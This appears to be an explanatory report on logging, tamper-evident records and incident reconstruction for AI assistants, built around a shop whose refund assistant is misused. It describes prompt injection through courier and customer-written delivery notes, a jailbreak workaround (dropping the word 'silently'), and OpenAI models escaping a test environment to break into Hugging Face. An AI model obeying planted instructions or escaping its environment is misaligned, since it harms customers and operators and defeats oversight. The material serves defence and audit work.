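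| A customer asks where a parcel is, and the courier's note tells the assistant to refund it | Courier | No | Prompt injection, with the customer as victim |
| A customer asks for a refund, and the courier's note reports broken china | Customer | Yes | Ordinary refund |
| A customer asks where a parcel is, after putting a refund instruction in the order's delivery notes | Customer | No | Prompt injection by the customer |

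If the log records the source in the last case only as "delivery notes", the customer looks like a victim. The log therefore needs to record who wrote each text as well as where the software found it.

It should also show when somebody last changed the text, whether the shop treated the source as trusted, and whether the customer could see it. Trust and visibility are among the nine dimensions that *The Devil is in the Context* uses to classify injections. A customer who couldn't see the courier's note is unlikely to have known about the instruction. Text from a trusted source can still be an injection, because the source's authority extends only as far as the user's task and the operator's policy allow. For example, the shop's returns manual can explain how to issue a refund, but it can't authorise one that nobody requested.

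These details show what the model read and who wrote it, but not which text made the model act. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a simple chronological log may show that an agent retrieved a page and then called a tool, but not whether the call's arguments came from the page, the user or the model. The paper proposes recording the links between actions and the material behind them as a graph. It also distinguishes influence from support, because a false note can cause a refund without justifying it.

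The shop can find some of these links by comparing texts. If the order in the refund call appears in the courier's note but not in the customer's messages or account, the note is the likely source. The comparison is less useful when the order also appears in the customer's messages or account.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* identified 23 incidents across 694 completed runs and left 277 runs unresolved under its authorisation rules. Only three of the 23 incidents had a recorded link between the first wrongful action and an earlier input that met the study's criteria. A separate set of 54 attack runs produced four more incidents. In all four, the recorded basis for the first wrongful action omitted the identifier of the material in question, although two of the agents had cited it earlier. The shop can use an agent's stated basis as a lead, but it shouldn't block or clear a customer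 on that evidence alone.

Microsoft's records partly distinguish the two kinds of attack. SharonNakibly explains that one flag marks a malicious prompt the user entered, and another marks instructions hidden in a SharePoint file, with a reference to the file so that an investigator can look for its author. The shop could make the same distinction in its points score, so that a flag on a courier's note adds nothing to the customer's total.

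### What agents add to the record

An agent may take 40 steps between a customer's message and its reply, and the log needs to record the inputs, outputs and tool results of each step. Google's guidance on secure agents recommends logging all of these, and intermediate reasoning where feasible. Some guidance also recommends logging the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

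Existing logging methods often fall short of this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies, including 16 on how to produce agent logs. The methods commonly recorded inputs, outputs, context and running data such as times and costs, but fewer recorded reasoning or permissions. Software can observe a tool call directly, but it can record reasoning only if the model exposes it, and a permission only if somebody has linked that permission to the action.

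For containment, it is probably better to record the agent's permissions first, before its reasoning. An entry such as "may refund up to $50 without approval" shows whether the agent exceeded its authority or the shop had given it too much, and the shop can copy the entry from its own settings. Reasoning can help explain a mistake, but a provider may not pass it on to the operator. Some programs reconstruct the reasoning afterwards from the inputs and outputs, but Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that the result is inferred, not recorded by the agent.

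Most methods in the survey collect data inside the agent's own software, where the context is available. A smaller group intercepts calls at the boundary with other systems, which can reveal activity missing from the internal log. Few methods do both. The shop can combine the two approaches by giving every tool call a number that appears in both the assistant's log and the payment software's log. This will also help the shop check whether either log is complete.

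If the chat assistant passes a complaint to a separate refund agent, it has to pass on the customer's code too. Otherwise the refund agent's log may identify only the assistant, and the employee can't trace the refund to a customer. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logs record exchanges between agents less consistently than they record individual model and tool calls.

OpenAI has also proposed giving users a ledger of what an agent did for them. A customer who had only asked about a parcel could then notice and report an unexpected refund, which might expose a planted instruction before any employee reads the log. The shop shouldn't rely on this, since a customer who has just gained $50 may choose not to report it.

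## How can an operator tell that the log is complete and unaltered?

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was testing a product that depends on Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log. He noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file's contents in an answer but left the file out of the audit record. Anyone who searched the log to find out who had seen that file would have missed these cases. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, written by Korman, gives the example of an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competitor.

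| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, describes the problem in a talk at the Black Hat security conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds it independently and reports it to Microsoft |
| 10 July | Copilot's behaviour changes while Microsoft still lists the report as "reproducing" |
| 2 August | Microsoft announces a full fix for 17 August |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells Korman that it has no plans to inform customers |
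| 19 August | Korman publishes the account |

Microsoft also declined to issue a *CVE*, a public reference number for a software flaw. It first told Korman that it issues CVEs only when customers need to act. That contradicted *Toward greater transparency* (2024), in which Microsoft had promised CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. Microsoft then explained that it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical".

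Korman accepts that the later explanation fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. The CVE programme's rules also recommend assigning a CVE number when anyone other than the supplier needs to assess a risk, and Korman argues that Copilot's customers needed to. That seems right, because the fix couldn't restore missing records, and a customer who doesn't know about the gap may treat an old log as proof that nobody opened a file. heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, adds that attackers had probably known about the flaw since the Black Hat talk.

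Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a post-fix test in which the audit record named the files, but one successful test can't rule out other gaps.

### Which component should write the record?

Some component had to fetch the file before Copilot could use it. If that component writes the log entry as it hands over the text, the model's answer can't affect the entry. A log that relies on the model to report what it did lacks this protection, because the model can leave things out by mistake or because a user prompted it to.

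At the shop, the payment software should therefore record each refund, the order database should record each lookup, and the software around the model should record what it sent to the model and what came back. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend the same division for agents. They call the code that runs between model calls the *harness*. It assembles the input, carries out tool calls and saves memories. In their design, the harness also writes every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and keeps the records in a store that the agent can't change.

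The same rule applies to a text's source. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the tool call that requested it solved the problem. The shop's software should label a note as the courier's because it fetched the note from the courier's system, regardless of what is written in the note.

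A log of tool calls alone would miss faults that arise before a tool is called. For example, if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops a restriction the user had set, no tool call shows the loss. Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 simulated agent runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7 percent of the faults, while records at every point where the harness moved information revealed 98.3 percent. Neither log gave a false alarm. The test probably overstates the fuller log's advantage, since the same two people chose the faults and designed the records meant to catch them.

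### How a hash chain exposes a change

Someone can still alter or delete a record after the right component has written it. An employee might edit the entry for a refund they shouldn't have approved, or an attacker who has taken over the log server might delete entries. A *hash chain* can make such changes detectable.

A *hash function*, H, turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, the *hash*. The same data always gives the same hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. In a chain, each hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

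*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 100. Later, somebody changes the refund in record 2 from $45 to $5.

| Record | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
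| 1: order 70412, $50 | 7 × 100 + 50 = 750 | 750 | 7 × 100 + 50 = 750 | 750 |
| 2: order 70415, $45 | 7 × 750 + 45 = 5,295 | 295 | 7 × 750 + 5 = 5,255 | 255 |
| 3: order 70419, $30 | 7 × 295 + 30 = 2,095 | 095 | 7 × 255 + 30 = 1,815 | 815 |

If the editor changes only the amount, a checker calculates 255 for record 2 but finds 295 in the log. If the editor also replaces 295 with 255, the mismatch moves to record 3. If the editor recalculates every hash to the end of the log, no mismatches remain, but the final hash changes from 095 to 815, which only someone who kept a copy of 095 can detect.

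Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Without record 3, the other two still form a valid chain that ends in 295, so again only a copy of 095 would reveal the deletion.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 entries. They edited or deleted an entry at ten different positions, and a plain chain revealed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the last entry because no later entry could expose it. In ten other forgeries, they replaced the end of the log with a different, correctly calculated continuation. The chain alone revealed none of these, but comparing the log with hashes published beforehand revealed all ten.

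An operator therefore has to keep the latest hash somewhere the person editing the log can't reach. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, does something similar for its customers' activity logs. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service produces an hourly file containing the hashes of the newest logs and the digital signature of the previous hourly file. A checking program works backwards from the most recent file, and AWS has it continue past any that are missing or invalid.

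The shop could email its latest hash to its accountant every hour. Somebody could still rewrite the records made since the last email, so a shorter interval leaves less of the log exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They consider this worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on who should hold the copy. For internal audits, they think a hash chain and write-once storage are enough.

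### The original work on secure logs

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combthe an existing kind of hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine uses the key to calculate a verification code for the entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An attacker who takes over the machine finds the current key but can't work backwards to earlier ones. They can recalculate the plain hashes, as the editor did in the example, but can't produce valid verification codes for the rewritten entries. A trusted second machine knows the starting key, so it can check the whole log.

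*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), the journal version, offers the same guarantee, which covers only entries made before an attacker takes over the machine. After that, the attacker controls what the machine writes. The 1998 paper also notes that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Prevention requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a paper printout.

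The 1998 paper adds that the problem disappears if the logging machine has a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one, because it can send each entry there as soon as it writes it. Many machines in 1998 had no such connection, but an AI feature that reaches its model over the internet usually does. For the shop, immediately copying every record to an account that its log administrators can't change is probably more useful than the chain, though the chain still helps check that the two copies agree.

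Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach write in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." Their 2009 design arranged the hashes in a tree so that checks needed less data. Proving that one entry belonged to a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes with a plain chain, but took three kilobytes with the tree. The shop's chain is much smaller, so a program can recalculate all of it every night.

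### What protected records cost

Shah and Kathrotia cite figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for hash-chained logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured these totals for the protected system on one Apple computer with artificial agent activity. An ordinary, unprotected log took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and the more detailed format together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes.

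About one event in 100 took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the system was closing a batch of entries and signing its hash. A customer waiting several seconds for an answer wouldn't notice the delay. Shah and Kathrotia's own software typically took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the kind of event, and its records averaged 524 bytes.

A shop with 10,000 customers who each send 100 messages a month would handle a million turns a month. The table assumes that each turn has four events, as in the refund record shown earlier, and 5,000 bytes of new text, including retrieved documents.

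| | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 4 million | 48 million |
| Event records, at 512 bytes | 2 GB | 25 GB |
| Conversations and documents | 5 GB | 60 GB |
| Total recording time, at 48 microseconds | 3 minutes | 38 minutes |

A year of the shop's records and text would fit on an ordinary memory stick, so storage cost is no reason to leave records out. That cost matters more to operators of large agent systems. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million agent runs a day, with 1,000 records each, would produce about half a terabyte of records daily, not counting the text. Agents that work by looking at a screen need more space, because a thousand saved screenshots can take up gigabytes.

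### Finding records that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects only the records that exist, so it could have passed every check while Copilot was leaving file names out of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

Some gaps are deliberate or documented. In March 2026, Anthropic warned business customers that its audit logs didn't cover Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and advised them not to enable it for regulated work if they needed an audit trail. Anthropic later announced records for both products in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, but not for sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Other gaps come from settings. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that one missing subscription can make Copilot activity silently disappear from a company's monitoring tools.

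The shop can't rely on its provider to fill such gaps. Anthropic offers API customers an activity feed, but the feed leaves out exchanges with the model and starts recording only when the customer turns it on.

Sequence numbers reveal some missing records, such as event 5,102 in a log that skips from 5,101 to 5,103. This works only if the assistant's software assigns the number before it sends the record. If the log server numbers records as they arrive, a record lost on the way leaves no gap. The software should also send a numbered "still running" record every minute, so that the shop can distinguish a quiet night from a broken connection. Sequence numbers can't reveal an action that bypassed the numbering software.

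To check that the log is complete, the shop needs a count from another system, such as the provider's billing figures, which cover every model call. If the shop's log shows 50,000 calls for a day and the provider billed 50,400, the software may have failed to record 400 calls. Some of the difference may be harmless. The provider may have completed a call after the shop's software stopped waiting, or its billing day may follow a different time zone. A separate API key for the assistant keeps calls from the shop's other programs out of the count.

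The shop should also compare the text tokens on the bill with those in the log. If the number of calls matches but the bill includes far more text, the log may contain shortened inputs. Extra calls on the bill could also mean that somebody has stolen the key.

Billing figures don't cover refunds, so the shop should compare the refunds in its log with the payment software's records. It should match them one by one, using the tool call number recorded in both logs, because the totals could be equal even if one refund were missing and another duplicated. Copilot customers may be able to make a similar comparison. Office 365 for IT Pros found that the conversation record in a user's mailbox now also appears to list the files Copilot consulted. But if one component supplies both lists, the same fault could remove a file from both.

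### Testing the log with planted sessions

An operator can also perform a known action and check whether it appears in the log. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), from the security company Datadog, reports such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 24 hours, they compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it records.

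Four kinds of change were missing from the audit log, including removing an agent's login requirement and changing its conversation logging. Somebody with permission to edit an agent could therefore have turned off its conversation log without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed all four in the autumn, but in November Datadog found two missing again. In March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

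A log that passes a check once may therefore fail it a month later. The shop could run a test session every night from its own customer account, asking for a parcel's location and a $1 refund to a company card. The next morning, a program would check that every expected record had arrived. The test should cover the chat assistant, the telephone assistant and every tool, because a fault may affect only one of them.

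Random losses take more tests to find. If the software loses 1 percent of sessions, one night of 20 tests has an 18 percent chance of revealing the problem, and 15 such nights have a 95 percent chance. Comparing the log with the payment software's records would probably reveal missing refunds sooner, because that comparison covers every refund. Test sessions are more useful for things that no other system counts, such as filter verdicts. Their wording should also vary, since the Copilot gap appeared in only some conversations.

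### Should the assistant stop when logging fails?

These checks may take a day to reveal a gap. If the assistant's software immediately detects that it can't save a record, it has to either refuse the request or process it without a record.

According to HashiCorp's *Audit Devices*, Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, does not complete a request until at least one of its logs has recorded it, because ignoring a blocked log "opens an avenue for attack". If the only log is blocked, Vault stops responding, so HashiCorp recommends keeping several. An investigator then has to combine them, since an entry may exist in only one.

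An attacker who can overload the log can act unrecorded if the assistant keeps working without it. Having the assistant refuse requests it can't log prevents this, but lets the same attacker shut it down for every customer. Shah and Kathrotia list this kind of flooding among the problems their design leaves open.

Official rules leave room for judgement about how to respond when logging fails. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists security requirements under which application servers must shut down by default when logging fails, "unless availability is an overriding concern". myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* reproduces a US government control that allows a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced service, and makes an exception if another way of logging exists. The basic control, in csf.tools' *AU-5*, requires alerting designated staff within a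 set time.

During most log server failures, the shop can keep running without losing records if its software saves them on a local disk and sends them when the server returns. At a million turns a month, records and text together take up about 10 megabytes an hour, so one spare gigabyte would last four days. However, an attacker who takes over the machine could alter the waiting records before anyone else has a copy.

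If the local disk fails too, the assistant can keep answering questions about parcels while refunds go to employees. This requires the payment software to save one record before it pays and another afterwards, and not to pay if it can't save the first. If it saved only the second, a failure between paying and saving would leave the payment unrecorded. Assuming one turn in 50 leads to a refund, a two-hour failure would delay about 55 refunds, while the assistant would answer about 2,700 other messages as usual.

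The shop can accept some unrecorded answers about parcels because they do little harm and the payment software still controls the money. An assistant that can open medical files should stop answering when it can't record its answers, because a single unrecorded answer could disclose a patient's history and leave the hospital unable to identify the patient.

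## How quickly can an operator reconstruct what the model did for one user?

Finding one customer's history takes time even in a complete log. Reconstruction time starts at 9:20 a.m., when the shop blocks the customer and a manager gives an employee the customer's name.

The block has already stopped this customer's losses, so the damage bound depends on the cut-off time but not on the reconstruction time. A slow reconstruction can still do harm. Other customers may be using the same message, and if a courier planted the instruction, the shop is keeping an innocent person locked out.

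### From a name to a supported account

| Step | Takes minutes if | Takes hours or days if |
|---|---|---|
| Match the person to a user code | One list links customers to codes | People use the feature without logging in, or have several accounts |
| Find all sessions | Every system stores the same code | Each system has its own codes |
| Put the events in order | Events have sequence numbers | Clocks disagree |
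| Fetch and read the text | The turn code opens the conversation | Another department has to approve access |
| Link tool calls to their effects | Both logs contain the tool call number | The employee can compare only times and amounts |
| Check whether other users did the same | The misuse left a pattern that a program can search for | Somebody has to read conversations one by one |
| Write the account | Each finding points to a record | Records are missing or contradict each other |

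Reading is a small part of the work if the shop has a message limit. At one minute per turn, it takes 50 minutes to read the messages of a customer who sends the full 50 in a day. Without the limit, a customer sending 30 messages a minute could send 22,800 before the block, and those would take 380 hours to read.

Getting access to the text of an exchange can take longer than reading it. In Microsoft's products, for example, an investigator who finds an exchange in the table of Copilot activity has to open another tool to read it, as Lepakshi explains in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (2025). If only one manager can approve that access and is away for three days, the investigator has to wait until the manager returns, even if the search itself takes seconds.

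A tool call may also have effects outside the operator's own systems. The entry "Paid" shows that the shop's payment software accepted a refund. The shop has to ask the bank whether the money has reached the customer's card and whether it can still recall the payment.

### The shop's incident with and without a shared code

Suppose the customer had four sessions, three with the chat assistant and one with the telephone assistant. The sessions contain 60 turns and six refunds, three before midnight and three after. The durations below are illustrative, not measured.

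| Step | Shared code | Separate logs |
|---|---|---|
| Match the person to a user code | 2 minutes | 1 hour |
| Find all sessions | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Put the events in order | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Fetch and read the text | 75 minutes | 5 hours |
| Link tool calls to their effects | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Check other customers | 90 minutes | 14 hours |
| Write the account | 60 minutes | 4 hours |
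| Total | 4 hours | 32 hours, or four working days |

When the systems share a customer code, the employee looks up the customer's name and finds the code C-20817. One search for that code returns the sessions from both assistants and the refunds from the payment software. Tool call numbers connect each refund to the turn that caused it. The employee spends 15 minutes getting access to the 60 turns and an hour reading them.

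The employee's reading showed that the assistant gave "damaged" as the reason for refunds on goods that nobody had described as damaged, so the employee looks for the same pattern among other customers. At one refund for every 50 turns, the shop pays about 20,000 refunds a month. A program could list the refunds with that reason where the customer's messages contain no word such as "broken" or "cracked". If it lists 40, reading those conversations at two minutes each takes 80 minutes.

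Now suppose the only identifiers are session codes in the chat log, phone numbers in the telephone log and order numbers in the payment log. The chat log shows that a refund went out but not for which order, so the employee has to find the customer's six refunds in the payment log and look for chat sessions in which a refund went out at about the same time.

Other refunds may fit equally well. If refunds occur independently at an average rate λ, and the employee has to consider a stretch of time *w* around each one, the chance that at least one other refund falls within it is

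1 − *e*^(−λ*w*).

At 20,000 refunds a month, λ is about 0.46 a minute. If the two clocks differ by at most five seconds in either direction, *w* is ten seconds and the chance of a rival match is 7 percent. With a difference of up to 30 seconds, *w* is a minute and the chance rises to 37 percent. The chance that each of the six refunds has only one possible match falls from 63 to 6 percent. Matching is probably less reliable in the evening, when more customers write.

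A wrong match can put an innocent customer's conversation into the reconstruction and leave out the relevant one. The shop can narrow the search window by measuring the difference between its clocks. The $1 refund from the nightly test session appears in both logs, so the gap between its two timestamps is the clock difference for that night.

Separate logs make the reconstruction less complete as well as slower, because even with better clocks an operator can't find sessions that left no record in another system. If the customer spent one session collecting refusals and another looking at other people's orders, neither session produced a refund to match.

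Checking other customers also takes longer because the employee has to match their refunds by time too. About 350 refunds went out between the first success and the block. At a little over two minutes each, checking them all takes 14 hours and covers only one night, whereas the search with a shared code covered a month.

### People who never logged in

A shared code helps only if it is linked to a person. If people can use an assistant without logging in, the log may contain only a session code, an IP address and some browser details. An IP address doesn't reliably identify a user, because many people can share one, especially on an office or mobile network, and a person's address can change.

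An order number doesn't reliably identify the user either. Suppose a visitor who hasn't logged in types order number 70412 and gets a refund. The number identifies the customer who placed the order, but a relative or a thief with the delivery slip could have typed it. The employee can tell which order the assistant refunded and where the money went, but not who requested the refund.

Agents make this harder to notice, because an employee may build one for colleagues and leave it open to everyone. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's investigator playbook includes searches that list a company's active agents, agents that can call outside tools and agents that don't require a login. A company can run these searches before an incident and decide which agents need a login. The shop could let anonymous visitors ask about opening hours but require a login before the assistant looks up an order.

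### Microsoft's investigator playbook

Microsoft published the playbook, *See What Happened*, in June 2026 for investigators who work with Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services. The playbook's three stages are scope (who, when and which service), context (what the system reached) and signal (the alerts). The context stage includes checking whether the access fits the person's normal work.

This order would help the shop because an employee who starts with the alarms would see one point against C-20817 and might stop there, without finding the six refunds in the customer's sessions.

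According to TechInformed, the method requires licences for four Microsoft products: Purview with its audit log, Defender for Cloud Apps, Defender XDR and Sentinel. Setting it up also requires a high-level administrator role and a workspace in which Sentinel can analyse logs. A company that discovers during an incident that one of these is missing loses time and perhaps evidence. Lepakshi warns that searches of the activity table return nothing if the company hasn't deployed Defender for Cloud Apps.

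The playbook also treats more than 50 Copilot events from one user in one hour as unusual activity worth checking. Neither that count nor a jailbreak flag proves an attack. Heavy users, automated processes and tests can all exceed 50 events an hour.

The threshold can also miss attacks. The shop's customer needed 17 messages and 40 minutes to get the first refund, and a customer limited to 50 messages a day can never exceed 50 in an hour. The shop would learn more by counting refusals followed by a refund.

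Two weak signs can be more informative together. For Azure, the playbook looks for a warning that a model's response contained login credentials, followed within an hour by somebody listing access keys or changing a deployment. This sequence suggests that someone used the credentials. Even if only the warning appears, the company should replace them, since their owner can't know who copied them.

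### An investigation of 17,000 events

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has described how fast it reconstructed a much larger incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attackers were AI agents rather than a user who had jailbroken a product, but the investigators similarly had to put the actions in order, find out which ones had succeeded and establish what the agents had reached.

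Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. The company had AI agents analyse the whole log to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days, but it based that comparison on past experience and did not run the same investigation without AI.

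Automation helped because there were so many failed attempts to review. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions led nowhere (Fortune, 2026), but an investigator still has to look at the failures because one may explain how the next attempt succeeded. A person can read all 60 of the shop's turns, so a model would save far less time there.

Hugging Face lost time at the start because it chose commercial models. The Stack reported that the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which had to include large numbers of real attack commands. An operator investigating a jailbreak may face the same problem, since the log contains the text that the safeguards look for. The operator should test its analysis model on an old incident before it needs the model for a new one.

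The two companies also lacked a shared code. OpenAI was investigating what its models had done while Hugging Face was investigating who had broken in. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some exposed credentials revoked. OpenAI realised that both were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July.

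An operator can reconstruct what the model did for one user more quickly if the operator and its provider both store the same safety identifier and request numbers. Otherwise, the provider can't tell which customer sent a dangerous request, and the operator has to match the two sets of logs by time.

### When a model's summary deserves trust

Hugging Face's example shows that models can make a long log manageable, but an operator also needs to know whether their findings are right. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, the October 2026 study of agent logs, tested this with 64 cases from a simulated bank. In each case, an agent had used a particular value, such as an account number, in an action. Before acting, it had been asked to cite its sources by short labels such as "in-3".

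Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the records and had to say whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. The researchers sometimes withheld the table matching each label to its record. Without it, a reader might guess that "in-3" meant the bill containing the account number, but could not confirm it from the evidence supplied.

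In 28 cases, the question about citations couldn't be answered without the table. The right response was to leave it open.

| Reader | Table | Correctly left open | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Missing | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Missing | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

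*The last column counts part of the unsupported answers. Luna gave two further wrong answers with the table, neither of them an unsupported claim.*

Sonnet guessed in 26 of 28 cases, and 22 of the guesses were right. The evidence it had seen didn't support any of those 22 answers, but someone who checked them against the full record would count them as successes and could easily miss the problem. The four wrong guesses would have looked just as convincing.

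In the same condition, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, but it failed to distinguish a likely connection from a recorded one. This matters when the shop uses the connection to decide whether to blame the customer or the courier.

Asking another model for a second opinion doesn't solve this, because without the table the two readers, Luna and Sonnet, gave the same true but unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases. Adding the agent's own explanation didn't help them find the relevant records. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, though the study is too small to show that explanations do harm.

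A simple program did better than both models. It searched for the exact value and looked up the labels in the table when one was available. It gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, including the ones it had to leave open. Even with the table, the models made between 12 and 16 mistakes on the citation question.

The cases came from only 13 tasks, and newer models may guess less, but no model can recover a link that nobody recorded. The study also didn't test human investigators, so it can't show how much time a model saves them or whether they would guess too.

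The shop can apply the result by splitting a model's summary into separate findings and requiring a record number for each.

| Finding in the summary | How the shop can check it |
|---|---|
| "The assistant refunded order 70412 at 20:40:12" | A program compares the tool call number in both logs |
| "The customer never mentioned damage" | An employee reads the customer's messages |
| "The courier's note caused the refund" | Text comparison can support it, but may not settle it |
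| "The customer knew the refund was improper" | No record can prove it directly, so the account should label it as an inference |

An operator should trust a summary only to the extent that its findings pass these checks, however fluent the writing is, and should treat any finding without a supporting record as unresolved. The log also contains text written by the attacker, and a model that reads it could follow a planted instruction, such as one to describe the session as harmless. The analysis model should therefore have no tools that can change anything, and the program that checks the record numbers shouldn't use a language model.

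### Finding other cases automatically

The bank study starts from an action the investigator already knows about. To find out whether other customers did the same, the shop needs a way to search many sessions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested one that doesn't require a model to read everything.

Their system first checks each action against fixed rules. A rule may cover a single action, such as a certain kind of command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, a language model acting as an auditor examines the action and the steps before it. The researchers had another copy of the model improve the rules and the auditor's instructions based on mistakes on practice data.

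The system is designed to stop actions before they happen, but its test set consisted of stored records of agents doing office tasks, with 81 harmful runs and 68 safe ones.

| Method | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Model audits per run | Text tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules choose actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
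| Improved rules choose actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved rules cut the use of text tokens by 69 percent and halved the false alarms, but missed seven more harmful runs. In two smaller simulations, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs each, the system caught every attack without a false alarm. Those attacks were probably easier to recognise, since auditing every action gave the same result.

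When the provider's safeguards refused a request from the auditor, Zhang and colleagues counted the refusal as a detection. Of the 59 harmful runs that the improved system caught, 14 counted only because of a refusal. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6 percent. In one case, the provider refused because the task asked for screenshots "silently" every few seconds, and removing that word was enough to get an answer.

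A system that has to decide whether to stop an agent can reasonably count refusals as alarms. But when the shop is reconstructing what the model did for one user, a refusal alone doesn't show misuse. The shop should have an employee read the session instead of recording it as misuse.

The rules missed two of the harmful actions because the log recorded browser clicks by the button's number and not its label, so a rule couldn't tell "Delete" from "Cancel". An operator whose agents use a browser should therefore store the label with the click.

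False alarms limit how widely the shop can search. Suppose it has 100,000 sessions a month and 20 contain a jailbreak. If the rates in the table applied, the system would find about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 5,900 other sessions. At five minutes each, reading the false alarms would take about 490 hours, roughly the monthly work of three employees. The false alarm rate could be much higher, because the same system flagged 24 percent of the safe runs in another set.

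The narrower search for unexplained "damaged" refunds left 40 conversations to read. The employee could make the search that precise because they had already read one case. After a known incident, an operator should usually search for that incident's pattern before running a general auditor over everything.

### How much people can review

Automated systems still leave doubtful cases to human reviewers, and even large companies have few reviewers. OpenAI has said that it sends conversations about plans to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts. It later described a plan to fully automate detection, under which only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to life, might reach a small, vetted group of people.

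Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that reviews millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. These reviewers look for dangerous conversations among all users, which is harder than reconstructing one named customer's history. But an operator with only one team needs the same people for both jobs.

A backlog grows quickly once cases arrive faster than people can close them. Suppose reviewers receive 50 cases a day and close 40. After 30 days, 300 cases are waiting, and a new one waits seven and a half days if the team works in order of arrival. Taking the most serious cases first shortens the wait for those, provided the system classifies them as serious.

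Reviewers also find mainly what they decide to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They weren't yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress, and the company didn't see how common such conversations were. The shop could make the same mistake by checking every suspicious refund but not whether customers had used the assistant to read other people's orders.

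### Reporting deadlines

That question can trigger a legal deadline. Three laws show how long an organisation may have, though they cover different events and only one is likely to apply to a shop.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
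| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, if the regulation covers them | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |

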